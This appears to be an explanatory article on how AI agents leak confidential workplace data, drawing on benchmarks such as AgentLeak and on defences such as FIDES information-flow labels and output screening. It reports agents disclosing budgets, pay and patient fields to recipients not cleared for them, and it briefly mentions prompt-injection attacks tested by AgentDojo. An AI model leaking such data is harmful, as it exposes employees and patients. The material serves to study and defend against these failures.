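Only Grok-3 reached 51%, and seven of the nine models were below 33%. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) gives an example of a violation. An agent negotiating a software renewal correctly gave the vendor usage figures and competitors' prices, but also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase its need for licences.

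Agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues. GPT-5 leaked something in 42% of messages to peers and 17% of messages to outsiders. With about 25 tasks of each kind, those rates represent roughly ten messages and four, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the same tendency appeared across the models. Agents also leaked more to superiors than to subordinates. An agent may recognise that a vendor should not see a budget but fail to recognise that a colleague on another team shouldn't see it either.

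When Fu and colleagues raised the number of essential and sensitive items from one of each to 12 of each, GPT-5 broke confidentiality in more tasks and left out more of what the recipient needed. A request to be "thorough" also increased leaks, and instructions that pointed to particular information nearly doubled the violation rate. That last result needs some care, because in the paper's example the manager tells the agent to mention a possible delay to Ethan's promotion. An agent that does so is obeying its user, and the manager is at least as much to blame for the leak.

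Language models created most of the simulated office. GPT-5.2 wrote the eight items for each task, simulated the email and calendar tools, and judged the messages. Three company employees checked a sample of 25 tasks and found them very plausible, with an average score of 4.88 out of 5. Each agreed with the "essential" and "sensitive" labels between 82.5% and 95% of the time, and any two of them agreed with each other 81% to 88.5% of the time, so even people who know office life evidently sometimes disagree about what a colleague may be told.

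In 38 of its 43 disagreements with the majority of the human checkers, the judge had missed a leak, so the true leak rates in the test are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones. Rates in a real office could be much lower, because every task in the test had four planted secrets that matched the search.

### Whether more capable models leak more

LeadDev summarises the study as "More capability means more leakage". The best evidence for this is a comparison of three sizes of GPT-4.1, in which the larger models conveyed more of the essential facts and also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models miss secrets in long documents, and that large ones are more inclined to satisfy the user.

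The claim does not hold across different developers' models. Qwen-2.5 32B leaked the second most but conveyed a smaller share of the essential items than GPT-5. Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 conveyed almost the same share, but Grok-3's violation rate was twice as high. More reasoning slightly reduced GPT-5's leaks, contrary to LeadDev's statement that more computing power only makes the problem worse.

Across all models and directions, the correlation between conveyance and violations was 0.39, so differences in conveyance account for about 15% of the variation in violation rates (0.39 squared). Some of that link is nearly unavoidable, since longer messages have more room for both essential and sensitive facts. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it left out nearly half of what recipients needed. It leaked about one sensitive item for every nine essential items it conveyed, and GPT-5 leaked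 about one for every eight. Grok-3 showed clearly worse judgment, leaking one for every three or four.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that more capable models leak more, with the same qualification. The researchers had pairs of agents with invented personal histories talk to each other, for example as a tenant and a landlord. They measured capability by how many of the necessary facts an agent shared, and their smaller models often leaked more than their larger ones. Models that reasoned before answering did leak slightly more. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B leaked 2.2% of the private facts, compared with 1.8% for the version without reasoning.

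A company choosing a model should therefore compare leakage between models that convey about the same amount of information. It can't assume that a smaller model will leak less, or that the next upgrade will solve the problem.

### What agents tell one another

Some companies divide a task between several agents, which gives information more ways to spread. Sharma and colleagues found up to three times as much leakage after six turns of conversation as after one. The final reader in their test sees what the agent says, whereas messages between a company's own agents may have no human reader.

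*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) recorded these messages in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, an agent has to arrange a patient's follow-up appointment. The patient's record holds 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires about three, such as the name and preferred times. Five models ran each scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent. Any appearance of a field that the task does not need counts as a leak.

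| Where the unnecessary data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% of runs |
| Anywhere measured | 43.2% of runs | 68.9% of runs |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, data leaked into the agents' messages or shared memory but not into the final answer. A company that checked only final answers would have missed all of these leaks. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with leaks in 17.2% of its answers and 76.8% of its internal messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of its answers and 28.1% of its internal messages.

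This definition of "leak" is strict. It counts one agent sending a record to another even when both work for a nurse who may read the whole record, so nobody has learned anything improper. The messages may, however, remain in logs and shared memory that other employees can read. The 68.8% is best understood as a measure of careless copying, which can lead to an internal leak.

The figure also varies between tests. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found unnecessary data in only 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the difference to the deliberate attacks in half of the main scenarios. But agents in the main test copied unnecessary data just as often without an attack (69.3%) as with one, so something else about the scenarios must explain the difference.

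Gupta and colleagues examine who learns what in 265 scenarios where a team shares one system. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may know it. A hospital discharge, for instance, may depend on whether a patient can walk unaided and has help at home, but not on the private details reported alongside them. Every task can be completed without revealing anything improperly.

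Even with state-of-the-art models, the agents did not reliably filter what they shared. They passed on private facts that looked relevant more often than clearly irrelevant ones. Giving each user a separate agent reduced violations considerably, but largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task needed. Memory helped agents keep to the facts that suited the task, but it also led them to share more information with users who should not have had it.

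### Labels that travel with the data

Wenjie Fu, the lead author of the office study, told LeadDev that "we cannot just trust the model itself". With *information-flow control*, software tracks what data an agent has read and blocks messages to anyone not cleared for that data, so the decision doesn't depend on the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES.

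Each file gets a label listing who may read it. When an agent combines several files, only people who may read all of them may read the result, so the software takes the intersection of the lists. For the HR manager's two files, this is

{HR} ∩ {HR, Sales} = {HR}.

Before the agent sends anything, the software checks that every recipient is on the resulting list.

| Step | What the agent has read | Who may read what it writes |
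|---|---|---|
| Opens the hiring plan | The plan | HR and Sales |
| Opens the pay file | The plan and the pay file | HR |
| Tries to email a summary to Sales | No change | HR, so the software refuses |

Because the check does not depend on the model's judgment or the email's wording, it would stop both "two sales managers will get 12% rises" and a vague hint about generous rises. Costa and colleagues apply the same rule to group chats, where every participant must be on the list, so it would also keep the contents of a restricted file out of a team channel.

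If the permissions behind a label are wrong, the label will be wrong too. If someone has accidentally shared the pay file with all staff, its label will include Sales and the software will let the email go out. A list of readers also captures only part of contextual integrity. HR staff may read both sick-leave records and promotion files, so the software would let an agent put an employee's illness into a promotion report addressed to HR. Gupta and colleagues' separate label for relevance would catch this, but someone has to decide what information each task needs.

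An agent can also reveal confidential information through its actions. Suppose it reads a confidential budget and sends Sales a recruitment form only if money remains. The form contains no secret, but Sales can infer from receiving it that money remains. Costa and colleagues deliberately do not block such indirect flows, because doing so would prevent an agent from taking almost any outside action after reading something confidential.

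### How blocking spreads

The main drawback is that once the HR manager's agent has opened the pay file, the software refuses everything the agent writes to Sales, even a summary that uses only the hiring plan or a note about a meeting room. Computer scientists call this *label creep*. It happens because the software can't determine which of the files the model used, so it has to treat every sentence as if all of them had influenced it.

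FIDES reduces the problem by letting an agent handle data without reading it. The software can store the pay file under a name such as "file 1" and show the model only that name. If the manager wants the file sent to the HR director, the model writes an instruction to send "file 1", and the software fills in the contents. The model never sees the salaries, so it can still send messages to Sales afterwards.

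When the model needs a fact from the file, an isolated second model can read the file and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The company's rules may allow this answer through because it carries so little information. Several such answers can still add up to a leak. Each yes or no can halve a salary's possible range, so seven answers can narrow it from £128,000 to £1,000 (2⁷ = 128). The software should also limit how many answers it releases from one file.

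Costa and colleagues measured the downside on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat settings. The figures below are for GPT-4o when it was not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules enforced | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
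| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Enforcement cut the ordinary agent's average success across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%, about 8 points more than the ordinary agent under enforcement, and the gap grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger model. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, mainly because GPT-4o had trouble using the stored names. In one chat task, the model listed all the channels although the user had named the right one. The list counted as untrusted text, and reading it restricted what the agent could do next.

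These figures do not measure how many tasks confidentiality rules alone would block. AgentDojo mainly tests whether outsiders can take over an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads, and many of the blocked tasks broke rules about untrusted text. Enforcement reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 against the ordinary agent to none. A company that only wanted to stop its sales department from seeing pay files would block different tasks, and perhaps fewer of them.

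Dividing work among agents can also limit label creep. The HR manager could use one agent to handle pay and another to message Sales, and the second would never open the pay file. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through groups of agents, without using a language model. Restrictions spread less when agents could contact each other directly than when messages went through a central coordinator, because those messages restricted the coordinator too. Restrictions also spread less when only a few agents had the sensitive tools.

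Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it gives a company more connections to watch. Five agents that can all contact each other have ten links, and 20 have 190. Gregory and colleagues count every tool call made under a restriction as lost usefulness. This exaggerates the practical loss, because a company's rules might allow many of these calls. But no arrangement they tried eliminated the loss, and they conclude that companies also need a way to lift labels.

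Other researchers try to make the labels more precise. *SPA* (2026) describes a design called CaMeL, which records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. In its tests, this removed more label creep than most competing methods and kept the labels of almost all the inputs that attackers had used. This is not a guarantee, so a company may not accept the method for its pay file.

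### Instructions and screening models

The simplest alternative is to instruct the model to keep secrets. Fu and colleagues tested two such instructions on GPT-5. A general warning to withhold sensitive information reduced the violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but conveyance fell from 93% to 81%. Asking the model to first consider the sender, the recipient and each item of information reduced the violation rate to 22.1% and conveyance to 85%. The second instruction seems the better compromise, but more than a fifth of messages still contained something they should not have.

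A company can also have separate software check each message before it goes out. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several controls on ordinary tasks chosen to provoke leaks. Without protection, 48% of final answers contained unnecessary data. A privacy instruction reduced this to 19%, two screening models from Meta to 6% and 8%, and an output filter to 1%. In messages between agents, the rate stayed between 29% and 31% with every control, because the screens examined only the final answer.

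The researchers then also filtered the internal messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, this cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That drop in task success is much smaller than in the FIDES experiment, but the filter used the test's own list of protected fields and of the fields each task allowed, which an ordinary company lacks.

Without such a list, software has to recognise secrets by their form or meaning. Searching for patterns such as account numbers is not enough, because 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes. On a separate set of test messages, pattern matching found 18% of leaks, while a language model found about 93% and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless passages. A screening model must also take the recipient into account, because a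 pay figure that would be a leak in another email is proper in one to the HR director.

Labels and screening work better together. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which the software around an agent labels its memory as soon as the agent reads sensitive data, so an attacker can't prevent the labelling by manipulating the agent. A second model then checks only whether a particular message is safe to release. The paper reports very low leakage.

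Suppose a company's agents send 1,000 emails a day. For 50 of them, the agent has read a file that the recipient isn't allowed to open, and five of those 50 contain something confidential. A screen with the error rates above would catch four or five of the leaks whether it read all 1,000 emails or only the 50. But it would raise about 62 false alarms a day if it read them all, compared with about three if it read only the 50. HR could easily review three held emails and release the ones that mention only the hiring plan.
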